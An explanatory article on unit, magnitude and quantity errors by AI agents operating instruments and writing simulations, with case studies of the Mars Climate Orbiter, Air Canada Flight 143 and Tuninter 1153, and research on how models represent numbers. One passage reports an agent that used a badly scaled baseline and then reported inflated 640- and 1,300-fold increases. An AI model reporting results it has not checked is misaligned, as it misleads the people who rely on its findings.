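# Unit, magnitude and quantity errors when AI agents carry out technical instructions

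## What counts as a unit, magnitude or quantity error?

A unit, magnitude or quantity error is a mistake that makes a number in a technical instruction represent the wrong amount. Engineers, nurses and pilots make such errors, and so do the AI systems that now operate laboratory instruments and write simulations. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system to run a syringe pump at 2 mL per hour, but the pump's software takes flow rates in microlitres per minute. Two millilitres is 2,000 microlitres, so the correct setting is 2,000 ÷ 60, or about 33.3. If the system enters 2 without converting it, the pump delivers 2 microlitres per minute, which is about 17 times too slow. The pump still starts, runs and dispenses liquid, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake.

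### How an AI system sets a pump

Such a system is built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues from patterns in very large amounts of earlier text. It reads and writes in tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 as five tokens, two of which are the comma and the full stop, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives every digit separately. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the pump example, this reasoning would include multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by 60.

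An AI agent is a language model that can act through software or machines as well as answer in text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that run a function and pass it named values. For example, an agent might call a function named "set_flow" with a value named "rate". A schema is the machine-readable description of the values a tool accepts. If the schema for "set_flow" requires only that the rate be a number, it allows both 2 and 33.3. The schema could also state the unit or set a range.

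Agents already do this with real equipment. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an agent that operated the pumps, valves and moving gantries of a flow-chemistry rig through its low-level device interface, which had a pump limit of 1 mL per minute. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an account of agents in an automated chemistry laboratory, an agent requested an acquisition time of 1.64 on a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument. The instrument's software allowed only 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 or 6.4, so the run failed with an error message. The 2 that reaches the pump produces no message, which makes it a silent error.

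### Quantity, dimension and the two factors

A quantity is a number together with its unit, such as 2 mL per hour; the 2 alone has no physical meaning. A unit is the agreed reference amount that the number counts. ISO's *Quantities and units*, an international vocabulary of measurement, defines a quantity more strictly as the property itself, such as a rod's length, and uses "quantity value" for the number with its unit. The same rod's length can be written as 5.34 m or 534 cm.

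A dimension is the kind of thing being measured, expressed in base quantities such as length, mass and time, regardless of the unit. Millilitres per hour and microlitres per minute both have the dimension of volume per time (L³T⁻¹ in ISO's notation), so the pump error is not a mismatch of dimensions.

A conversion factor turns a value in one unit into the same quantity in another. ISO defines it as the ratio of the two units: a kilometre over a metre is 1,000. For the pump it is

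$$k = \frac{1\ \text{mL/h}}{1\ \mu\text{L/min}} = \frac{1000}{60} \approx 16.7$$

The error factor compares the amount the machine delivered with the amount the person wanted:

$$\text{error factor} = \frac{\text{executed quantity}}{\text{intended quantity}} = \frac{2}{33.3} = 0.06$$

An error factor of 1 means the quantity is correct, 10 means it is ten times too large, and 0.1 means it is a tenth of what it should be. Real equipment rarely achieves exactly 1. On the rig in *Self-Building Labs*, a nominal draw of 650 µL appeared on camera as a packet of 638 to 642 µL, an error factor of 0.98 or 0.99, which is ordinary imprecision. In a scale error, the digits may be right but the power of ten or the unit is wrong, and the result can be off by a factor of a thousand.

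A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how large an error is. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering contest on AI energy use that accepts a numeric answer only if it is within 0.1% of the correct value. An answer that is 1% off and one that is a thousand times too large both get zero for accuracy.

### Types of error

Unit, magnitude and quantity errors overlap in practice. In a unit error, a number has the wrong unit. In a magnitude error, the amount is far too large or too small, whatever the cause. In a quantity error, the instruction uses the wrong kind of quantity, such as a mass where a volume belongs.

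The simplest case is a wrong unit of the same dimension, such as entering 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, which overstates the weight by a factor of 2.2. Confusions of this type helped destroy NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter and left an Air Canada airliner without fuel in 1983. The error is harder to notice when the factor is much smaller. The American and British gallons share a name but differ by about twenty percent, according to GNU's *Units*, the manual of a widely available conversion program.

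A prefix error has the right base unit but the wrong multiplier. Confusing micro with milli makes a value 1,000 times too large or too small. Some prefixes also have similar symbols. Deci (d) and deca (da) differ by a factor of 100, and milli (m) and mega (M) by a factor of a billion. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of language models that help build physics simulations, records an example from Anthropic's Claude. Carbon has a molar mass of 12 grams per mole, or 0.012 kilograms per mole. The simulation used 12 kilograms per mole, with the right digits but the wrong prefix, and the reaction calculation was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

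A misplaced decimal point also shifts a value by a power of ten, as when 0.5 mg becomes 5 mg. Misreading a separator can have the same effect. In the United States and Britain, 1,234 is more than a thousand, but in much of Europe and Latin America the same characters mean a little over one. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the two conventions with 922,436.38 and 922.436,38. Each number contains both marks, so a reader can work out which convention applies, but 1.234 on its own could follow either.

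Confusing mass with volume is the standard example of using the wrong kind of quantity, and English makes the mistake easy because the ounce is a unit of mass and the fluid ounce a unit of volume. There is no fixed factor for converting between mass and volume, because the conversion depends on the density of the substance. GNU's program can convert two cups of sifted flour to grams only because its data file lists densities for baking ingredients. The confusion does almost no damage with water, because a gram of water fills about a millilitre. But five grams of ethanol fill about 6.3 mL, so an agent that dispenses 5 mL delivers only 79% of the intended amount. Quantities with the same dimension can also be different kinds by convention, as energy and moment of force (the turning effect of a force) are, so a check that compares only dimensions would miss an error that swapped them.

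Even an agent that has all the units right can mishandle the conversion between them. It can leave the conversion out, do half of it, turn it upside down or apply it twice. The pump instruction contains two conversions, one of volume and one of time, which gives several ways to go wrong:

| What the agent does with 2 mL per hour | Number sent to the pump | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly | 33.3 | 1 |
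| Converts nothing | 2 | 0.06 |
| Converts millilitres only | 2,000 | 60 |
| Converts hours only | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Divides by the conversion factor | 0.12 | 0.0036 |
| Applies the conversion factor twice | 556 | 16.7 |

In general, if the right answer is *k* times the stated number, omitting the conversion gives an error factor of 1/*k*, converting twice gives *k*, and inverting the conversion gives 1/*k*². Inversion is therefore the most damaging when *k* is above 1. A pump limit of 1 mL per minute, like the one on the rig described above, equals 1,000 in this pump's units, so it would block the setting of 2,000 but allow the other four wrong settings.

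*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) gives a clear example of omission. A question asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model running with its reasoning mode off, correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave the final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a case of inversion, in which a density formula used the reciprocal of the molar mass and the simulated reactions fell almost to zero.

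Temperature needs separate treatment because its common scales have different zeros. A temperature and a temperature difference convert by different rules:

$$T_C = \frac{T_F - 32}{1.8} \qquad\qquad \Delta T_C = \frac{\Delta T_F}{1.8}$$

Both rules use 1.8 because an interval of one Celsius degree corresponds to 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, according to NIST, the American standards institute. The 32 belongs only to the rule for actual temperatures. In the GNU manual's example, 45 °F on a thermometer is 7.2 °C, while a change of 45 °F is a change of 25 °C. An agent that must warm a sample by 45 °F and subtracts the 32 will warm it by 7.2 degrees Celsius instead of 25. This confusion can occur even when the software works correctly. The manual warns that if a user enters 45 °F as a temperature but requests the result in the program's unit for Celsius differences, the program returns 280.37, the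 temperature in kelvins. For temperatures on these scales, the error in degrees is a better measure than the error factor, which is of little use because 0 °C is an arbitrary starting point and ratios of Celsius readings are meaningless.

Some magnitude errors involve no identifiable unit mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that correctly stated that free zinc inside cells sits at roughly 10 to 100 picomolar (trillionths of a mole per litre). It then simulated a "normal" cell at 0.46 picomolar, which is the same unit but 20 to 200 times too low. The agent reported 640-fold and 1,300-fold increases in cancer cells, where a properly scaled baseline would have given about 6-fold to 60-fold. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, a GPT model set an inlet velocity to 14.6 metres per second when the flow, pressure, temperature and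 tube size implied 3.45. That factor of 4.2 matches no usual conversion between units of speed. The paper still puts this error in the same class as the molar-mass error, "unit / parameter calibration", so a count of that class includes errors that are not unit errors.

### Where the error starts

Any of these errors can occur because the instruction is ambiguous, because the model misreads a clear instruction, or because it reads the instruction correctly but then calculates wrongly.

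"Set the flow to 2" is ambiguous because it gives no unit. Whoever carries it out must fall back on a unit convention, meaning the unit that a document, program or team uses when none is written. Ordinary software does this too. GNU's unit conversion program takes "gallon" to be the British one on a computer with British language settings and the American one otherwise. A person or an agent can ask instead. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), which tested an agent that writes laboratory protocols, found that the main source of errors was the agent making assumptions when it could have asked the scientist, such as assuming that a balance did not need zeroing. The resulting protocols were "structurally valid but semantically imprecise". The paper's examples do not concern units, but an agent can guess a missing unit in the same way.

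A model that reads "Set the flow to 2 mL per hour" as 2 mL per minute has misinterpreted the unit, which is a different error from miscalculating, such as dividing 2,000 by 60 and getting 333. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) makes the same distinction for mathematical work, listing "units misinterpretation" among false premises and putting simple arithmetic mistakes in a separate class of calculator errors. Arithmetic often accounts for the smaller share of errors. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors of arithmetic and algebraic manipulation made up 23.2% of all reasoning errors, and misreading figures, tables and charts was the second most frequent single class. Those problems were general mathematics, so the shares may well differ for instructions full of units.

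It is hard to tell from the output whether a model misread a quantity or miscalculated it. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) has separate classes of medical calculation error for a wrong value or unit taken from the patient's notes, a missing or wrong unit conversion, and faulty arithmetic. Its example of a wrongly extracted value is a model that treats micromoles per litre as milligrams per decilitre, and its example of a unit conversion error is a model that uses 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. These are practically the same error. If the substance is creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to judge kidney function, 134 micromoles per litre is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the model's figure is too high by a factor of close to 90 under either label. With the boards, Mistral Small 4 may likewise have lost track of the request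 for metres, or kept it and skipped the division by 100, and Atta-Duncan cautions that the transcripts do not identify the internal mechanism.

A model can also carry over an error from an earlier step. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports tests with faulty unit conversions planted in the chain of thought. GPT-4o mini built on one planted value and gave 9,600 seconds as its final answer, whereas such errors had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Mistral Large. Many of the test questions did not specify a unit for the answer, so an unexpected unit was not always a mistake.

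The sorting is imperfect, but it separates errors that respond to different remedies. Wang and colleagues gave 940 clinical calculations to Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model from Meta. When the model wrote Python code for the computer to run, instead of working through the sums in prose, arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 91. Unit conversion errors fell only from 204 to 181, and wrongly extracted values rose from 301 to 416. Another language model assigned these labels, and its agreement with human experts was about 75% on both arithmetic and extraction errors, so the small change in unit conversion errors may be noise, though the fall in arithmetic errors is too large to be.

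## How did wrong units destroy a spacecraft and leave an airliner without fuel?

Most of the mistakes described so far happened in tests and simulations, where they did little harm. People working with ordinary software and instruments made similar errors on two airliners, in 1983 and 2005, and on a spacecraft in 1999. In each case, investigators established where the wrong number arose and who had a chance to notice it.

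### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the spacecraft and operated it day to day, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine to brake into orbit, passed behind Mars and never sent another signal.

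The orbiter kept its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other. Sunlight pressing on the solar array slowly twisted the craft, and the wheels had to spin increasingly fast to resist. Before the wheels reached their maximum speed, small thrusters fired to let them slow down. Each firing pushed the craft slightly off its path, so the navigators had to include every firing in their model of the trajectory.

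The size of a nudge is an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the file that carried these impulses to the navigators required newton-seconds. The program on the ground that produced the data, SM_FORCES, wrote pound-seconds. The two units are related by

$$1\ \text{lbf·s} = 4.45\ \text{N·s}$$

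If a firing delivered 10 pound-seconds (44.5 newton-seconds), the file contained the number 10 and the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds. The model then included only 22% of the real impulse. This is the same omitted conversion as in the pump example, with an error factor of 1/*k*. Both units measure impulse, so a dimension check would not have caught the error. The software on board the spacecraft did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

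The error from a single thruster firing would have mattered little, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, so the total push missing from the model was 10 to 14 times larger too. The orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight twisted it much more than it twisted the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical arrays. The original plan was to flip the orbiter by 180 degrees every day so that the twists cancelled. Engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators how that would affect the trajectory.

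The board described the result as small errors introduced over a nine-month journey, but the navigators did not use the faulty files in their calculations until April 1999. For the first four months, formatting mistakes made the files unusable, so the navigators estimated the nudges from emails telling them when a firing was taking place.

#### Warnings before arrival

Within about a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could see that something was wrong with their model of the thruster firings, but they could not easily tell how large the error was. They measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust acted across that direction. This sideways push brought the spacecraft closer to Mars than they estimated.

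Better evidence was available. The spacecraft routinely calculated and transmitted its own velocity changes, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the units problem. The navigators also computed the orbit from Doppler data, from range (distance) data and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the craft closer to the planet than the others did, but nobody resolved the difference. The team discussed such conflicts by email instead of filing them in the project's formal anomaly-reporting system, where somebody would have had to close each report.

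The last planned course correction took place on 15 September. From then on, each new estimate of the closest approach was lower than the one before:

| Stage | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Planned, with the correction of 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimated during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimated about an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Reconstructed after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |
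| Lowest altitude the orbiter could survive | 80 km |

Every estimate the team had before the burn was above 80 km, so the orbiter appeared safe if the estimates were right. There was some reason to distrust them, because random errors would have scattered the estimates in both directions, and these only fell. The board found that the team had not done enough statistical analysis to understand how far the real path might be from the calculated one.

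A fifth correction manoeuvre could still have raised the orbit. The team discussed it shortly before arrival but did not carry it out. They had not completed the analysis, tests and procedures it required, and had no agreed criteria for using it. The command sequence for entering orbit, already on board, left no time to upload and verify another manoeuvre. Changing the orbit might also have delayed the orbiter past the date when the lander needed it as a relay. The people involved also did not fully grasp how much depended on the decision.

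The engine started on schedule. Just over four minutes later the signal disappeared behind Mars, 49 seconds earlier than predicted. The board could not tell whether the orbiter broke up in the atmosphere or passed back out of it and went into orbit around the Sun. The velocity discrepancies had been present for more than five months when the navigators went through them with the spacecraft engineers on 27 September. Two days later the teams found the factor of 4.45 that explained them.

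The board listed eight contributing causes. The first two were the undetected error in modelling the velocity changes and the navigators' unfamiliarity with the spacecraft. Most of the navigators had joined shortly before launch, had missed the design reviews and ground software testing, and assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor. The third cause was the failure to perform the correction manoeuvre. The other five were organisational: a poor handover from development to operations, poor communication between teams, too few navigators, inadequate training, and a verification process that did not properly cover ground software. The operations group was flying three missions at once. Apparently nobody had tested SM_FORCES end to end against its specification.

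### Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, a Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel over Manitoba. Lockwood, a Manitoba judge and the only member of the public inquiry, spent 18 months investigating the shortage and reported his findings in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985).

The trouble began with the fuel gauges. A two-channel digital processor drove them, and if one channel failed, the other was supposed to take over. A badly soldered coil cut the power in one channel from 5 volts to 0.7, but because of a design error the processor did not switch. In Edmonton the night before, a technician had found the gauges blank. He disconnected the bad channel by pulling its circuit breaker, and the gauges came back. In Montreal, a second technician pushed the breaker back in to run a test. Then the fueller arrived and distracted him, and he left the breaker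 in, with the gauges blank again.

Captain Pearson, who took over the aircraft in Montreal, was not surprised by the blank gauges because he had misunderstood the incoming captain to mean that the aircraft had been flying that way since the previous day. The technician's log entry from Edmonton recorded that he had found the gauges blank, but not that he had restored them. Air Canada's rules required at least two of the 767's three gauges to be working before it could leave. Pearson had read the rule, but came to believe, wrongly, that the airline's maintenance centre had authorised the flight.

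#### The calculation

Without gauges, the crew and technicians had to measure the fuel with drip sticks, calibrated rods that slide out from under the wing and show the depth of fuel in each tank. A table on board converted centimetres to litres. The flight plan was in kilograms, so somebody then had to convert litres to kilograms, at about 0.8 kg per litre of jet fuel. The fueller instead supplied 1.77, the weight of a litre in pounds, which was the correct figure for every other aircraft type in Air Canada's fleet.

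The sticks showed 7,682 litres in the tanks, and the flight needed 22,300 kg. Lockwood's reconstruction of what the group then did, set beside the correct sum, is:

| Step | As calculated in Montreal | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks, in litres | 7,682 | 7,682 |
| The same fuel, "in kilograms" | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 | 6,180 |
| Still to load, "in kilograms" | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 | 16,120 |
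| Still to load, in litres | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 | 20,036 |

The fueller suggested rounding up to 5,000 litres. The calculation used the same wrong conversion factor twice, first making the fuel on board seem 2.2 times as heavy as it was, then making the number of litres still needed too small. The amount added was a quarter of what was needed, but the total in the tanks was short by a factor of only about 2.2 because they already held 7,682 litres.

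The aircraft left with about 12,700 litres, or roughly 10,200 kg. Just after eight in the evening, at 41,000 feet, instruments warned of low fuel pressure. Pearson turned towards Winnipeg, 120 miles away, but both engines stopped during the descent and the electronic displays went dark. Pearson, an experienced glider pilot, glided the airliner to a disused air base at Gimli. He side-slipped to lose height and touched down within 800 feet of the start of the runway. The nose wheel had not locked, so the nose scraped along the concrete, which helped stop the aircraft before it reached families camping at the far end for a weekend of drag racing. Everyone on board got out safely.

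#### Why the checks agreed

The people involved checked their figures. The technicians measured the tanks again after fuelling, and Pearson used a circular slide rule to confirm that the arithmetic was correct. Multiplying 12,682 litres by 1.77 gives about 22,450, above the required 22,300. At Ottawa he asked for another measurement. The sticks showed 11,430 litres, the local fueller supplied a factor of 1.78, and the slide rule gave a little over 20,000. That matched what the crew expected to have left after the first leg, so it seemed to confirm the Montreal calculation.

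These checks all converted litres to "kilograms" with the same kind of conversion factor. If every weight in a calculation is too large by a factor of 2.2, the weights still add and subtract correctly, and a second calculation with the same conversion factor will agree with the first, however carefully someone does it. The new measurements in Ottawa only checked the depth of the fuel, which had been right all along.

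A check against something outside the calculation would have caught the error. Fuellers and pilots called the factor, 1.77, "specific gravity", which properly means a substance's density relative to water's. Jet fuel is lighter than water, so its specific gravity has to be below 1, and 1.77 was impossible. The flight manual gave 0.80 and a formula for reaching kilograms, but nobody consulted it. One technician in Montreal thought he should divide the result by about two, but he had run out of space on his paper and left the sums to the others.

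That same morning in Edmonton, a different fueller and crew had done the conversion correctly on the same aircraft. The captain there knew the factor was around 0.8. The fueller knew how to convert because he did it regularly to check whether his truck would run short, though it was not part of his job. Nine days earlier in San Francisco, after an Air Canada 767 had arrived with blank gauges, United Air Lines mechanics worked out its fuel in kilograms, even though they normally used non-metric units.

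Nobody in Montreal had both that knowledge and a clear duty to apply it. The 767 was the first type in Air Canada's fleet to measure fuel in kilograms, and only four of the twelve on order had arrived. No one seems to have told the fuellers that it needed a different conversion factor. Larger aircraft had previously carried a third crew member who looked after the fuel, but the 767's computers allowed the airline to fly it with two pilots. Without the third crew member, the flight operations department assumed that maintenance would do any manual fuel calculation, while maintenance assumed this was not its job. Neither group was trained to do it.

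### Tuninter Flight 1153

A wrong indicator can mislead a crew even when all its labels are correct. On 6 August 2005, an ATR 72, a twin-engine turboprop operated by the Tunisian airline Tuninter, ditched in the sea near Palermo on its way from Bari to Djerba. Sixteen of the 39 people on board died.

Italian investigators found that technicians had replaced the fuel indicator the night before with one made for the ATR 42, a smaller aircraft with differently shaped tanks. The airline's parts database wrongly listed it as suitable for both aircraft. At Bari the indicator read 2,700 kg, five times the 540 kg actually in the tanks. This was a magnitude error rather than a unit error, because the indicator correctly displayed kilograms but calculated them from the tank signal using the ATR 42's conversion rule.

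Here too, people had seen signs of the error. Before an earlier flight, the captain noticed that the fuel seemed to have increased overnight, with no refuelling slip to account for it. He accepted the explanation that a previous crew had kept the slip. When the aircraft took on fuel in Tunis, nobody compared the amount pumped in with the change in the reading.

After the engines stopped, the gauges still falsely showed plenty of fuel, so the pilots spent the glide trying to restart the engines and did not set the propellers and speed to glide as far as possible. The investigators later had two crews who knew the tanks were empty fly the same descent in a simulator. One reached the runway at Palermo and the other came down a mile short. Pearson's gauges were blank, so he had no false fuel reading to mislead him in the air.

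### The unit slip or the missing checks?

The official accounts name different causes for the loss of the orbiter. NASA's board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in SM_FORCES. A week after the loss, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, had said, "The problem here was not the error", in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999). He blamed the agency's systems engineering and checks for failing to detect the error. He later approved the board's report.

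Part of this disagreement comes from NASA's procedures, which defined a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain of events that policy, practice or individual compliance could have controlled. Under that definition, an early coding mistake will nearly always be named the root cause, however many times people later failed to catch it. The definition doesn't measure how much each event contributed. The board itself wrote in the same report that mistakes happen on all spacecraft projects and that processes are usually in place to catch them in time.

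The board leaned further towards the second reading in its next report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000). It described a project that had accepted large cuts in money and staff under the agency's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy and was then not disciplined enough in developing, validating and operating the spacecraft. On this account, using pound-seconds was the sort of mistake any project should expect.

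At the Air Canada inquiry, counsel for the pilots and their association argued that the main cause was too little fuel, a direct result of using the wrong conversion factor. Counsel for the airline argued that nobody was to blame, because an unlucky chain of events had disabled three safety nets: the gauges, the rule against flying without them and the manual measurement. Lockwood accepted neither account in full. He found that the pilots' account was true but did not explain how so many people had come to use the wrong factor. The airline's account treated the three failures as unrelated, but the blank gauges had led to the misuse of the rule, which had led to the manual calculation. He called the popular story of a metric mix-up "simplistic and inaccurate", and placed much of the responsibility on the airline's management.

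By his own arithmetic, the conversion from volume to weight gave a figure in pounds that everybody took for kilograms. That seems to be a confusion between metric and Imperial units, although he wrote that there had been none, only a faulty step from metric volume to metric weight. He also counted the mixed fleet among the contributory causes and urged the airline to adopt a single system of measurement.

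At the earlier fuelling stop in San Francisco the gauges had also failed, and in Edmonton the fleet was just as mixed, but people there converted correctly and the aircraft had enough fuel. The accident therefore required the conversion error in Montreal, and neither the faulty processor nor the mixture of units was enough to cause it. An Israeli airline pilot told the inquiry that he flew aircraft with gauges in four different units and that his airline trained its pilots in the conversions. But the Montreal error would have done no harm if the gauges had been working, or if the captain had obeyed the rule that grounded the aircraft without them.

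Both readings therefore describe something that had to happen, but they suggest different remedies, and the second suggests the more useful one. The specification already clearly ruled out the orbiter's unit error, but the programmers didn't follow it and nobody tested whether they had. Restating the rule would have changed little, whereas one test of the file against a known thruster firing would probably have exposed the error, a factor of 4.45.

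The second reading still needs a qualification, because "absence of checks" is the wrong description of Flight 143. The crew checked repeatedly, but every check depended on the figure in doubt. Hindsight is also a danger, since after any accident an investigator can find some test that would have prevented it.

Air Canada's changes and the NASA board's recommendations were meant both to prevent unit errors and to catch any that still occurred. *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety*, the last part of Lockwood's inquiry, lists the changes that Air Canada had already made. New charts converted centimetres on the drip stick directly to kilograms, and the fuel form no longer used the term "specific gravity". Pilots and technicians now had to calculate the fuel separately and compare their answers, look for gross errors, and check the amount pumped in against the change in fuel on board.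 Nobody made that last check in Tunis in 2005. NASA's board told the lander project to audit the units in all data passing between the two organisations and to compare its main navigation results with those of other methods.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

These investigations concerned people, instruments and conventional programs, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference from how the errors worked. The inference is strongest for the orbiter, because SM_FORCES passed its results to another program much as an agent passes a value in a tool call. The receiving program took in a number, and the digits alone did not show whether it was in pound-seconds or newton-seconds. The written specification required the right unit, as a syringe pump's manual may, but the program still accepted a value in the wrong one. One remedy that such cases suggest is to send the unit with the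 number.

AI agents can also repeat the mistake made in the checks on Flight 143. An agent that reviews its own working, or hands it to a second copy of the same model, may reuse the wrong conversion factor, much as GPT-4o mini built on a planted conversion. If it does, a clean result doesn't show that the factor is right, just as Pearson's slide rule check didn't.

A third similarity is the loss of human knowledge when a machine takes over a job. Automation on the 767 replaced the crew member who used to keep track of the fuel, and nobody noticed that his knowledge was gone until the automation failed. A laboratory that hands dosing and dispensing to an agent could likewise lose a technician's sense of what a normal amount looks like.

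Unlike a language model, SM_FORCES was ordinary software that made the same mistake every time. Once engineers had found the factor, they could correct all the data together, which is how they arrived at 57 km. A language model may convert a quantity correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so finding one bad conversion does not reveal which of the others are bad. If two runs disagree, however, that shows something is wrong, whereas the figures in Montreal and Ottawa never disagreed. Runs can still all agree on a wrong answer if they misread the instruction in the same way.

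An agent may also leave less time to catch an error. The navigators had more than five months between the first anomaly and the loss, and they had tracking data from the real spacecraft to compare with their model. An agent can go from instruction to action in seconds, and nothing measures how much the pump delivered unless somebody has fitted a sensor. The accidents also can't show how often agents will make such errors, because investigators study the flights that fail. The inquiry heard about the correct conversion in Edmonton only because the same aircraft ran out of fuel that evening.

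The largest difference may be in why the errors occurred. The people in Montreal didn't know how to convert litres to kilograms. First Officer Quintal told the technicians that he had never done the calculation, and they replied that they hadn't either. Training is an obvious remedy for that, but a much less obvious one for Mistral Small 4's mistake with the boards, because ignorance of how many centimetres are in a metre is unlikely to have caused it.

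## Why do language models misjudge numbers with units?

If ignorance doesn't explain errors like the one with the boards, they may come from how models represent numbers and what their answers depend on. Most research on these questions uses small models or makes models answer without writing out any reasoning, so it is better evidence of how these errors can arise than of how often a leading model makes them.

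### How a number reaches a model

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with its position in a fixed vocabulary. The model has an embedding for each vocabulary entry, which is a long list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict text. Nothing in this procedure gives the token "38" a larger value than the token "9". They are separate entries, like "cat" and "kettle", and any order between them has to come from how people use them in writing.

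Place value is another difficulty, because the token "436" can mean 436, 436 thousand or 436 thousandths, depending on the tokens around it. Splitting numbers into single digits doesn't avoid this. A model reads from left to right, so when it reaches the 4 in 4359 it can't yet tell whether the digit means four, forty or four thousand. Units are also tokens, so a dose in grams may differ by only one token from the same number of milligrams, even though it is a thousand times larger.

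Training produces some representation of magnitude. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and pick the larger of two numbers. These classifiers were much more accurate than the model's own written answers, which got worse with longer numbers. Even with several worked examples in the prompt, every model in the study struggled when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

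Models also seem to represent numbers digit by digit. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, but *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that when the model added several such numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. About 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last. If the model placed numbers along a line, most of its errors would be small. When it compared pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit, it was right 94% of the time if that was the ones digit and 92% if it was the hundreds digit, although the larger gap should have been easier to judge. An error in one digit can matter a great deal. For example, if 142 mg becomes 342 mg, the amount is 2.4 times as much.

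Some newer models still make this kind of error. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting the items in long lists. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was sometimes off by a round hundred but had the last digit right. The most common wrong answer from Gemma 4, a smaller Google model that answered immediately, was ten too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was never off by 50 or 100, but its lists had at most 300 items.

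### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.9

Models that could solve Olympiad-level problems drew attention to these weaknesses in 2024 when they said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. *Number Cookbook* (2024) mentions this error along with failures on sums such as 8/7 + 3/5, and compares the models to a careless student who understands the method but gets the answer wrong.

The usual explanation is tokenisation. A tokeniser that groups digits splits 9.11 into 9, a full stop and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a full stop and 9. The first two tokens match, so the comparison depends on the last, and 11 is larger than 9 as a whole number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of the field, classes the mistake as a tokenisation artefact. This explanation also predicts the direction of the error. By the same logic, a model would rank 0.25 mL above 0.5 mL, because 25 is larger than 5.

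A rival explanation is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a lot of writing. Software version 9.11 is later than version 9.9, verse 9.11 of a book follows verse 9.9, and 9.11 can also be a date. A model trained on such text might apply the wrong ordering however its tokeniser splits the number. Researchers can test this by suppressing the parts of a model that respond to dates or verses and asking it to compare the numbers again. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) helped make such tests practical by providing a description of every neuron, or basic computing unit, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

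The two explanations make different predictions. If tokenisation were the only cause, a model that receives each digit separately should answer correctly, because the first digits after the point are 1 and 9, and the wording around the numbers should make no difference. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that in Llama 3.1 8B the failure depends on the format of the prompt. Its experiments compare the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" with the same question after a "Q:". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so the way the tokeniser splits them could not explain a change in the answer. Both causes could also operate together, since a single token for 11 would make it easier to read 9.11 as a version or verse number.

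It's less clear whether current models still make the mistake. Ni writes that state-of-the-art models frequently do, but the close studies used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A model that writes out its reasoning can also line the numbers up as 9.11 and 9.90 before it answers. The case is therefore useful evidence about how such errors arise, but it says little about whether the leading models of late 2026 make them.

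### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

To compare quantities with units, a model has to account for both the number and the size of the unit. In "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", the larger number belongs to the smaller length. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) examines how models answer such questions.

The study tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 family. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and two had also been trained to follow instructions. The questions covered metric lengths and masses, imperial lengths, and mixtures of the two systems, with numerals from 0.001 to almost 10,000. The models had to name the larger (or smaller) quantity immediately.

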